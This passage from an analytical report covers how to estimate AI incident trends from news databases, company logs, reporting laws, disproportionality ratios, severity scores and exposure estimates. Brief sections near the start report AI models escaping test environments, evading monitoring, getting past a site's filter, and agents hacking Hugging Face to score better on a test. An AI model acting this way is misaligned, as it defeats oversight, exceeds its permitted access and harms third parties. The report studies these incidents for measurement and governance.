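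An estimate from these databases would still be useful if it were labelled as the number of incidents that reached the news. If this estimate rose from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year while list A grew from 400 to 620, the list would have grown by 55% but the incidents in the news by only 20%, so most of the list's growth would have come from more thorough collecting. To estimate how many incidents never reached the news, an analyst needs a list that doesn't depend on journalists, such as court records, insurance claims or companies' own logs.

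### What companies find in their own records

Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which the companies' models had done something problematic, such as getting around safety restrictions, escaping from closed test environments or trying to evade monitoring. Many of the episodes had not been made public. Most were not known to have caused harm in the real world, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave.

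The company records show that public databases miss a lot of misbehaviour, but not how much harm they miss. By AIID's definition, an escape attempt in a test designed to provoke one is an incident only if it harms someone or nearly does. So we can't conclude from AIID's total of fewer than 2,000 entries that it misses more than nine in ten incidents.

These numbers also depend on how much a company tests. Mills reports that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one set of experiments where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could not complete the task any other way, it tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts and a million runs would produce 15,000.

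The number of incidents a company records depends on how much it tests and how well it monitors, as well as on how often its model misbehaves. If a company runs 200,000 tests, its model misbehaves in 2% of them, and its monitors catch a quarter of those cases, it records 1,000 incidents. If the next year it runs a million tests, the rate falls to 1%, and its monitors catch 80% of cases, it records 8,000. The log grows eightfold even though the model misbehaves half as often. A company that tested and monitored carelessly would have a short log.

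*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an index of AI incidents, raises the same concern about investment in detection. It adds that the disclosures mix harms that may have occurred with harms the companies prevented, for instance by banning an account. A larger enforcement team would therefore raise the count of "incidents" while making users safer.

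Deciding what counts as one incident is no easier inside a company. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents accessed a United Nations data site more than 16,000 times between April and June 2026 and got around a filter that was blocking them. A company could count this as one incident or as more than 16,000.

The finding came from an independent report based on data from the research firm Transluce, so the case also suggests a way to check a company's log against outside research. If outside researchers find 40 episodes and the company had already logged 10 of them, its log captures about a quarter of the episodes that outsiders can see. The log could capture a different share of the episodes that leave no public trace.

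### What mandatory reporting would add

Laws can require companies to report incidents they would rather keep quiet. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring | Serious incidents | National authorities |
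| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, and some security breaches and losses of control | State emergency services office |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A few large frontier developers | Similar to California | New York State |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Researchers will have no Article 73 reports to count until those rules apply.

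None of the four provisions requires the authorities to publish individual reports. California's law requires an annual summary from 2027, but in anonymous and aggregated form, so outsiders could not check it for duplicates or match it against a public database.

The reporting thresholds are high. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to do better on a cybersecurity test. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance research institute. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, except in certain cases where a model deceives its developer. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. A register with a threshold like California's might have no entries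 in most years, which is too few to show a trend.

Definitions may also take years to settle. The United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later it still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

Many harms involve no one whom these laws require to report. Allmendinger and colleagues classified 3,828 of their 9,001 incidents as malicious use, such as scams and deepfakes. For 1,706 of those, the sources named no organisation that had provided or used the system. Requiring developers to report will reveal few such cases if nobody knows whose model the scammer used.

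A legal duty to disclose also does not guarantee that companies report much. Publicly traded American companies must disclose in their filings any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with 1,901 incidents and found that the companies had reported only 33, or 1.7%. In one case, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 Amazon workers went to hospital. Amazon's next annual filing mentioned no harm from AI. This did not necessarily break the law, because the incident was probably too small to matter to Amazon's investors.

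The filings also show that mandatory disclosures can rise with publicity. The share of companies disclosing some kind of AI harm as a risk rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Companies began to disclose a kind of harm on 972 occasions, but only 6% of these came within twelve months after an incident of that kind involving the company. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to a shared shock after the release of ChatGPT. Using the filings to measure harm would therefore have confused companies' growing awareness of AI risks with an increase in harm.

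GovAI's brief recommends that reporting laws also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, better ways to trace an agent to its operator, and some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These changes would make the records much better for learning from failures. They would also increase the number of reports, so a chart of reports over time would need a break at the date each change took effect. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, a federal bill would override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, which would require another break.

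Companies' confidential reports to regulators could help estimate how many incidents the public databases miss. A regulator could take all the incidents of one kind reported to it in a year, look for each one in AIID, and publish only the totals. If 200 of the reported incidents met AIID's definition and AIID had 30 of them, its capture probability for that kind of incident would be about 15%. If the regulator did this every year, analysts could see whether that probability was changing.

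## Comparing kinds and severity of incident within a database

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine or what share of its side effects were reported. They can still compare what the reports describe. If 20% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, against 2% of the reports about all other drugs, that drug deserves a closer look. Specialists use the term disproportionality for how much more often a kind of harm appears in reports about one product than in reports about the others. Calculating it requires only numbers from the database.

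### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 2,000 reports about AI systems, and 200 of them concern a chatbot called System X. The numbers are invented.

| | Self-harm | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System X** | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| **All other systems** | 60 | 1,740 | 1,800 |
| **Total** | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The **proportional reporting ratio (PRR)** divides the share of reports about one system that concern, for example, self-harm by the same share for all other systems. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed it with reports from Britain's Yellow Card scheme in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*.

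**PRR = (40 / 200) / (60 / 1,800) = 20% / 3.3% = 6.0**

The **reporting odds ratio (ROR)** compares odds instead of shares. X has one self-harm report for every 4 reports of other harms, while the other systems have one for every 29.

**ROR = (40 / 160) / (60 / 1,740) = 7.25**

Both ratios would be 1 if self-harm were equally common in the two groups of reports. Neither depends on how many people use X. If X's users tripled, and its reports of every kind tripled with them, the PRR would still be 6.0 and the ROR 7.25. The ratios would also stay the same if people became more willing to report X's failures, as long as this applied equally to every kind of failure.

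*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) sets out a common rule for flagging a product and a harm for investigation. The PRR must be at least 2, there must be at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, must be at least 4. System X passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 102 and a 95% range for the PRR of 4.1 to 8.7.

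PRRs from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula. The formula in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) swaps the rows and columns of the table. It divides X's share of the self-harm reports (40%) by its share of all other reports (8.4%), which gives 4.75. The ROR is 7.25 either way.

### Ratios from a handful of reports

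Suppose the same database has 2,000 reports, of which 10 are about a small chatbot and only two concern accidental poisoning. If poisoning were unrelated to the choice of chatbot, we would expect 10 × 2 / 2,000, or 0.01, poisoning reports about this chatbot. If one of the two does concern it, the observed number is 100 times the expected number, and a single mistaken report could have produced that ratio.

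Bayesian methods deal with this by assuming in advance that most ratios are close to 1, and letting the reports move each estimate only as far as their number justifies. One of them produces the **information component (IC)**. In a large database, the formula in the review by Tan and colleagues comes to approximately:

**IC = log₂[(O + 1) / (E + 1)]**

O is the observed number of reports and E the expected number. An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. The 1s added to O and E hardly affect the IC when both numbers are large, but largely determine it when both are tiny.

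The other widely used method comes from the statistician William DuMouchel, who estimated from the whole database how the true ratios are spread out and then used that spread to correct each one. In its simplest form, the correction is:

**corrected ratio = (O + α) / (E + β)**

The constants α and β describe the spread. DuMouchel's full version blends two such spreads, one for the many product-harm pairs with a ratio near 1 and one for the few with a real association. The table uses 0.5 for both constants, as Tan and colleagues do in an illustration.

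| | Observed | Expected | Uncorrected ratio | With the IC's correction | With the simple form of DuMouchel's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot, poisoning | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| System X, self-harm | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The correction almost eliminates the alarm about poisoning but barely changes the result for System X. Most AI systems have few entries in any database, so analysts of AI incidents should use one of these corrections.

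### How a ratio can rise when nothing gets worse

Suppose a television documentary about System X leads people to report 40 older cases of self-harm that they would not otherwise have reported. This stimulated reporting brings X's self-harm reports to 80 out of 240, or a third, and raises the PRR from 6 to 10, although no more people have been harmed.

The PRR would also look worse, rising to 10, if the company made X safer by halving its other failures. X would then have 40 self-harm reports among 120, again a third.

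Lawsuits can distort a ratio much more than this. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million American reports for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV medicine that is the subject of mass litigation over bone and kidney damage, had an ROR of 157.9. Lawyers had submitted 84.5% of its cases. When the researchers used only reports from health professionals, the ROR fell to 6.3. In Canada and Japan, where litigation had less influence on reports, it was 6.2 and 10.5.

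An analyst of AI incidents could likewise calculate a ratio with and without the entries that come from lawsuits. But many harms from chatbots come to light only because a family sues, so the ratio without lawsuits isn't necessarily the right one. If the two ratios differ greatly, the result depends on litigation. A ratio that stays well above 1 without the lawsuits, as it did for tenofovir, is a better reason to investigate.

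The people who use a product also affect its ratio. Diabetics have a higher risk of pancreatitis, so a diabetes drug can appear to cause it. Similarly, lonely or depressed people may be more likely to choose a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner. If X is a companion chatbot, the analyst could limit the comparison to other companion chatbots. Suppose those chatbots have 250 reports, 45 of them about self-harm. The PRR for X is then 20% / 18%, or 1.1, and the signal almost disappears.

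That could mean either that X's users explain the original ratio or that all companion chatbots encourage self-harm. Cutroneo and colleagues describe this problem for cancer drugs. Many of these drugs damage the heart, so comparing a new one only with other cancer drugs can hide the damage it does. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

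### Masking

A surge of reports about one harm can hide a signal about another. Specialists call this masking. Suppose 20 of X's original 200 reports concerned leaks of private data, against 90 of 1,800 for other systems. The PRR for leaks was 2.0, which just meets the usual threshold. After the documentary, X has 240 reports, still with 20 about leaks, so the share about leaks falls to 8.3% and the PRR to 1.7. The rule no longer flags leaks, even though X leaks as much data as before.

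Reports about a different product can distort the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) even more. Suppose 10 of 200 reports about System Y concern dangerous medical advice, as do 18 of 1,800 reports about other systems. Y's PRR is then 5% divided by 1%, or 5. If a mass lawsuit adds 300 reports of dangerous medical advice from System Z, the share of such reports among other systems rises from 1% to 15%. Y's PRR falls to 0.33, which makes Y appear unusually safe. Leaving out Z's 300 reports brings the PRR back to 5.

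Qi and colleagues measured masking with 34 common drugs, such as antihistamines and statins, that have no plausible link to osteonecrosis. The drugs' RORs should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16. Removing reports about the drugs that dominated the osteonecrosis cases raised the median to 0.38. A drug with an ROR of 1 in the full database therefore appeared in osteonecrosis reports about six times as often as drugs that don't cause it.

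Important masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events, according to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*. AI incident databases hold thousands of entries, not millions, so they are probably more vulnerable to masking. For example, the search for incidents in Kosovo cut the share of every other kind of entry by about a tenth in AIID's batch from May to July 2026.

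### Why a ratio is not a risk

X has 40 self-harm reports and the other systems together have 60. If half of all users use X, then X has fewer self-harm reports per user than the other systems. A PRR of 6.0 therefore does not mean that X's users are six times as likely to harm themselves.

Researchers in drug safety often make this mistake. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, cite an estimate that more than 66% of published analyses over-interpreted their results, for instance by claiming that a drug caused the harm or by calculating how often the harm occurs. More than 75% left out details needed to repeat the work. A group of 34 experts responded with a 14-item checklist, READUS-PV. Fusaroli and colleagues strongly advise against using the ratios alone as a measure of risk. Cutroneo and colleagues want researchers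 to call a high ratio a "signal of disproportionate reporting", a term the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also uses in its guidance.

There is some evidence that the ratios track real risks. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a comparison of 15 pairs of drugs and side effects in which the ratios correlated with relative risks from observational studies. But the researchers chose pairs that regulators had already acted on, which makes agreement more likely. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations in this literature as moderate to weak.

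They also warn against reading a ratio below 1 as evidence that a drug protects people from a side effect, because patients and doctors may just report it less often. Regulators therefore use the ratios to decide which reports to read first. Finding out whether the drug caused the side effect requires examining the reports, and then studies with known numbers of patients.

### Using these ratios on AI incidents

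Nobody appears to have published a PRR or ROR analysis of AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety. The closest work is the OECD paper on shares of media coverage, but it does not compare AI systems. The method in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* compares a group's complaints with those of customers in general, so it requires the number of customers in each group.

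Existing data allow this kind of comparison. Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents involving children. In 146 of them, the main failure was a design that led people to rely on a system too much or to treat it as human. A child suffered psychological harm in 49 of these 146 incidents (34%) and in 30% of the other 1,185. The ratio of these proportions (the PRR) is 1.1, with a 95% range of 0.9 to 1.4, so the data show no clear association between this kind of failure and psychological harm.

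The result is similar for the study's largest category of failure, which contains 398 incidents in which someone used AI in a way that violated the norms of the setting, such as a school. The most frequent harm in that category was to a child's dignity or identity, with 147 cases, but the PRR is only 1.05. Labelling errors may have hidden a real association, because random errors tend to pull ratios towards 1. The researchers treat the results on types of failure as provisional.

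A regulator could use high ratios to decide which companies to ask for logs. But 50 systems and 20 kinds of harm give 1,000 ratios, and about 25 of them would have a 95% range entirely above 1 by chance, even if all the systems were alike. Someone would have to read the entries behind each high ratio before accusing a company.

The same arithmetic can compare two years instead of two products. Suppose a database grows from 1,000 entries to 1,550, and entries about self-harm grow from 20 to 62. Self-harm's share of entries has doubled, from 2% to 4%. The share would not change if the editors were working harder on all subjects. But it would rise without any change in harm if they had become especially interested in self-harm or had lost interest in other subjects.

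### Ranking companies and kinds of harm by their totals

Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of them. A chart of these totals would look like a ranking of the most dangerous AI companies.

The sample excludes private companies, however. Across all 9,001 incidents they collected, the researchers linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, so OpenAI would rank second if it were included. TikTok, Anthropic and X have the next most incidents among the excluded companies.

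The researchers also warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Suppose an American company causes 200 harmful events and the databases record 20% of them, while a company in a country with little press coverage of AI causes 400 and the databases record 2%. The American company would have 40 entries and the other company 8, five times as many entries for half as many events. The American company may also have far more users, which would raise its total even if each use were safer.

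Rankings also depend on which organisations are held responsible for an incident. The study counts the organisation that provided the AI system and the one that used it in its business, but not a company whose general-purpose model was one component of someone else's product. A model developer that sells mostly to other businesses would therefore have a low total.

Disproportionality does not make such a ranking valid. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, comparing two drugs by their ratios would require evidence that people report the side effects of both equally often and in the same way. Comparing different kinds of incident within one company is safer, as Allmendinger and colleagues do in one of their checks. Alphabet had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 66% of its system failures, but not before any of its harms to society as a whole, such as damage to the news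 media. Heavy press coverage of Alphabet increases the totals for both kinds of incident, but it can't easily explain this difference in prior warnings.

Ranking kinds of harm by their totals is just as misleading. Jiao and colleagues counted 316 incidents in which AI sexualised a child and 79 of addiction or compulsive use, but the databases mostly miss slow, private harms like compulsive use.

### Why the share of severe incidents misleads

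Instead of relying on the total number of incidents, researchers can check whether incidents are becoming more severe, usually by measuring the share of entries that describe severe harm. This share also depends on reporting, because databases record severe harm more completely than minor harm.

Suppose a database has 100 entries in one year, 10 of them deaths, and 400 the next year, 20 of them deaths. Deaths have doubled, but their share of entries has halved, from 10% to 5%, so a company could truthfully announce that the typical AI incident is becoming less severe.

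A database might record 10 deaths and 90 lesser harms in one year, and 20 deaths and 380 lesser harms in a later year, so that deaths fall from 10% of entries to 5%. If the database caught 80% of deaths in both years, actual deaths rose from about 12 to 25. If 9,000 lesser harms occurred in each year, the database went from recording 1% of them to about 4%. In that case, the share of deaths fell only because people reported more of the lesser harms.

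The error can also go the other way. If journalists tire of minor chatbot mistakes and those entries fall from 90 to 40 while deaths stay at 10, the share of deaths doubles to 20% and AI appears to be getting deadlier.

### Counting only harms that almost always get recorded

An analyst can avoid this by ignoring the share and counting only harms so severe that nearly all of them reach the database. If the database records at least 80% of deaths in the first year and recorded deaths then double, actual deaths have risen by at least 60%.

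The analyst has to show that the database records almost all cases of the harm, because even severe harms can go unrecorded. The Canadian study of a life-threatening skin reaction showed that a reporting system can miss 96% of cases of a disease that puts people in hospital. The analyst can test whether the database is complete enough by taking an independent list of such harms and looking for each one in the database, separately for each year.

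Suppose a state's regulator lists 25 deaths in driverless car crashes in one year and 40 in the next, and the database contains 23 and 37 of them. It caught about 92% both times. With only 25 deaths in the first year, the true share of deaths it catches could have been as low as 75%. If that share then rose to 100%, better reporting would have increased the recorded deaths by at most a third. Recorded deaths rose by 61%, so actual deaths would still have risen by about 20%.

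The regulator's list already shows the trend for that state. The test is still useful because it can justify relying on the database in places with similar press coverage but no such list. Abraham and colleagues found that AIID hardly followed California's collision records, but they compared all collisions, most of them presumably minor, so their result does not show how well AIID covers fatal crashes.

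Deaths linked to chatbots would probably fail the test. A coroner records every suicide, but may never learn that the person had been talking to a chatbot. If more families begin to check their relatives' chat histories, the number of deaths recorded as linked to chatbots will rise even if the actual number does not.

Counting only grave harms also leaves few events. If the true rate of deaths were the same in both years, 20 or more of 30 deaths would still fall in the second year about 5% of the time. An analyst may need to combine several years to see a trend.

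### How AIM and the MIT tracker grade severity

AIM separates incidents from hazards, but a fatal crash and a dented car can both count as incidents. A rise in the number of incidents therefore does not show how serious they were.

The label can be unreliable, as the close vote on the NYU ransomware prototype showed. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model recheck whether harm had occurred in the incidents AIM listed and whether AI had contributed to it, and then merged duplicates across databases. This left 6,129 incidents that came from AIM alone, though AIM had already listed 9,218 in the spring. The difference also includes duplicates and events that the researchers counted under AIID or AIAAIC, so it isn't an error rate.

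MIT's AI Incident Tracker grades severity in more detail. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, it has used a language model to classify 1,600 entries from AIID. The model scores each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. The scale builds on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity for a later version of that framework, and MIT added numerical criteria to make the scores more objective.

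Separate scores are useful because one incident can be minor in one respect and serious in another. Jiao and colleagues describe a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. Nobody was injured, so the score for physical harm should be low, but the score for human rights should be higher. An analyst who counts "severe" incidents has to decide which scores to use and use the same ones for every year. These scores also don't measure the quality of the evidence, which is the purpose of the Loss of Control Observatory's evidence scores.

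MIT's pilot comparing language models with two experts also covered severity. Several models matched the experts' final agreed labels at least as well as the experts had matched each other. That is encouraging, but less so if the experts often disagreed. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement between two people on a similar task, judging whether an incident carried a plausible risk of a worst-case outcome. Agreement was 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so the researchers treat those labels as indicative only.

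Even a fairly accurate model can create a false trend in severe incidents, because minor ones are so much more numerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are truly severe, and the model labels 90% of these and 2% of the others as severe. It will label about 38 entries as severe, of which 18 are correct and about 20 are wrong. If the next year has 4,000 entries, and again 20 are truly severe, the model will label about 98 as severe. Severe incidents will appear to have multiplied by 2.6, though their number has not changed. People can remove this false trend by checking every entry that the model labels severe, which in this example means reading 136 entries instead of 5,000.

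Switching to a model that grades more strictly can also produce a false trend. In MIT's test, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did best and at least matched the tracker's current model, Sonnet 4, on most classifications. If MIT switches, it should regrade all the old entries with the new model.

MIT claims on its tracker's harm severity page that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer incidents rated negligible each year. A fall in negligible ratings could mean that AI is producing worse content, or that AIID's contributors have stopped submitting trivial cases. If a category went from 30 negligible and 10 severe incidents to 10 negligible and 10 severe, its average severity would rise even though the number of severe incidents had not changed. To test the claim, an analyst could count only the incidents rated 4 or 5 in each year, read each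 of them, and check a sample from every year against a list that does not come from the news.

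## Measuring incidents against the amount of AI use

To tell whether driverless cars are becoming more dangerous, an analyst has to divide the number of deaths in their crashes by the exposure, in this case the amount of driving. Even a complete list of the deaths would not show this by itself.

Whether the rate of incidents rises or falls can depend on what the incidents are divided by. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Americans filed about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud with the FBI in 2024 and about 73,000 in 2025, and fraudsters probably used AI in many of these cases. The number of American adults who use the internet stayed at about 249 million, so complaints per user rose by about half. But fraud attempts with deepfakes seem to have multiplied over the same period, so complaints per attempt probably fell. The rate per user is useful for estimating how likely an American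 is to lose money, and the rate per attempt for judging whether people are getting better at spotting scams.

A good unit of AI use counts the opportunities for the harm in question. For robotaxi crashes, miles driven is a better unit than the number of cars, because parked cars rarely cause crashes. The unit should cover the same people, places and dates as the incidents, and it should mean the same thing in each period being compared. Tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, don't meet this last condition. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that newer "reasoning" models can use vastly more tokens for slightly better answers. Harm per token would therefore fall even if each answer did as much harm as before.

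### The SORT template and its four classes

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template, SORT, for making these choices explicit. The analyst fills in the four blanks in the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Their main case study is about chatbots and self-harm.

| Part | Meaning | In the chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
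| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the exposure for two periods, using direct measurements, such as official crash reports, where they exist. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources or, failing that, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or if the top of their range is more than a hundred times the bottom, the method doesn't allow an estimate. The result is no more reliable than the weaker of the two estimates.

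The two trends together determine a class:

| Class | Harm rate | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | rising | rising or flat | Act urgently and investigate the causes |
| Mitigating | falling or flat | rising | Keep monitoring, since safeguards seem to work |
| Concentrating | rising or flat | falling | Protect the people who are still exposed |
| Receding | falling | falling or flat | Keep the current measures |

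A case is unclassifiable if the analyst can't establish one of the trends. The classes don't reflect total harm, which grows even in a "mitigating" case whenever use rises faster than the harm rate falls.

### From users to harmful conversations

The cleaned incident databases contained a handful of chatbot self-harm cases a year, far too few for a trend. Mengesha and colleagues therefore worked down from the number of users to reach the 2.4 million and 4 million mishandled conversations mentioned above:

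1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in the months between with straight lines.
2. About 18% of these users were in the United States. ChatGPT received roughly 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots at first and 60% later, so the researchers scaled the figures up to cover its competitors. This gave about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
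3. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, that is about 51,000 Americans a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. Adding up the months gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
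4. From OpenAI's published test results, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT gave undesired answers in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these shares to every chatbot.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Mishandled conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
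| Share mishandled | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The harm rate fell to about 56% of its former value, so the case counts as "mitigating". The paper inverts the fraction in this step, giving it as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but its conclusion is correct.

### How far to trust the estimate

The harm rate in this calculation is the average share of bad answers. If there were half as many users, or if 0.3% of users had such conversations instead of 0.15%, harm and exposure would change by the same factor and the rate would stay the same. This matters because the estimate of users is doubtful. It implies 243 million American weekly users, nearly the number of American adults who use the internet, so it must count many people once for each chatbot they use.

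The result therefore depends almost entirely on the 60%, 20% and 8%, and OpenAI warned against using its test results this way. It chose test conversations that were likely to provoke bad answers, and wrote that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The true number of mishandled conversations is probably much lower than 2.4 million or 4 million.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. OpenAI estimates that its recent safeguards and improved model reduced bad answers about suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual use. By the researchers' figures, the share of ChatGPT's answers that were bad fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%. But clinicians who compared the October version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer bad answers. With the clinicians' figure, the average share of bad answers for 2025 would be between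 43% and 49% instead of 33%, and the harm rate would have fallen only to between 70% and 80% of its former value.

The estimate also applies one company's percentages to all chatbots. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026, and companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently. If ChatGPT handled two thirds of conversations in 2025 and all its competitors were still giving bad answers 60% of the time, the overall share would be about 42%. The conclusion would therefore hold even if competitors had failed to improve, though it could be reversed if they had got worse.

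Comparing whole years misses changes within 2025. Under the researchers' assumptions, chatbots mishandled about 31,000 American conversations a week in January 2024, about 150,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025. Total harm rose by a factor of 1.7 from one year to the next, but by the end of 2025 weekly harm was back to about its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this kind of rise and reversal.

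The incident databases contributed almost nothing to this result because they supplied only a lower bound of 2 or 12 cases, while the estimate was in the millions. Under the paper's procedure, analysts should not draw a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either year, and AIID had two for 2024.

### What the simulation adds

The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, so the 12 million conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 18 million. They then drew random values for all four estimates many times and classified each set. They reported that 58.6% of the sets were mitigating, 31.6% were unclassifiable and 9.8% were escalating.

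These percentages differ from the shares of the random draws. With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and stays within 5% of its old value in the rest. The method then reduces its confidence to the gap between falls and rises, about 68%, divides that between the two classes in proportion to their shares of the draws, and labels the remainder "unclassifiable". The adjustment is reasonable because an even split between rises and falls should count as ignorance, but the 31.6% is not the share of simulations that were unclear.

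A bigger problem is that the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated one from the other, so in about one draw in ten for 2024, mishandled conversations outnumber total conversations. The researchers also chose the factors of 2 and 1.5 by judgment, and larger factors would make the result less certain. The 58.6% is a reasonable summary of how sure they were, but it isn't a measured probability.

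### Cases without a usable denominator

The paper's appendix applies the method to four other kinds of harm, but the method can classify only one of them, harm from driverless cars. Two of the other three involve attackers, who do not disclose how often they try.

The telecoms company Verizon recorded 117 breaches at large financial companies in one twelve-month period and 50 in a later one, while its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall among large companies probably reflects which firms sent data to Verizon. No source records how many attacks these companies faced, successful or not, or which attacks involved AI.

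The same difficulty arises with deepfake investment scams. Complaints and attempts both seem to be rising, and the researchers suspect that attempts are rising faster, but they could not show it. The FBI's first count of investment fraud complaints that mention AI was for 2025, about 4,400, so there is no earlier count to compare it with. Victims may also not know that the video was fake.

The American Civil Liberties Union documented two wrongful arrests a year after mistaken facial recognition from 2022 to 2024. Federal agencies ran about 60,000 facial recognition searches over several years, but nobody totals the searches by state and local police, who run most of them. Researchers instead used the share of jurisdictions with the technology, which they had to project from 2020. Their range for 2025 was 25% to 56%, too wide to compare with a few known cases.

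### Crash reports that companies must file

Driverless cars are best suited to calculating a harm rate, because US companies must report crashes and at least one publishes the miles its cars drive. Since 2021, the Standing General Order of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. This makes the data much less dependent on the press, but the number of reports still needs correcting.

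*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined the reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records covered 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and two companies often had to report the same crash. General Motors, for example, duplicated every report from its subsidiary Cruise. A quarter of the 977 incidents happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm striking a car.

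The rules then changed on 16 June 2025. According to a notice that NHTSA issued in May 2026, the amended order set a minimum amount of damage for less severe crashes and mostly ended the double reporting. Both changes reduce the number of reports even if the cars crash as often as before. NHTSA keeps separate data files for the periods before and after the change.

Mengesha and colleagues' comparison of 2024 and 2025 spans this break. They count 537 reported incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Few companies publish their mileage, so the researchers used trade association figures and Waymo's announcements to estimate 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. On these estimates, the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, and their simulation assigns a 91% weight to "mitigating".

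The new threshold could explain that entire fall. If about 60% of the 2025 miles came after the change and the cars crashed as often as before, companies would have to have reported about 2.8 crashes per million miles after the change, or 30% of the old rate, to produce the fall. That is plausible, since Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of the crashes reported under the earlier rules were, or might have been, serious enough for an ordinary driver to call the police. A sound comparison would use only crashes that companies had to report under both versions of the rules, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

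### Waymo's cars and human drivers

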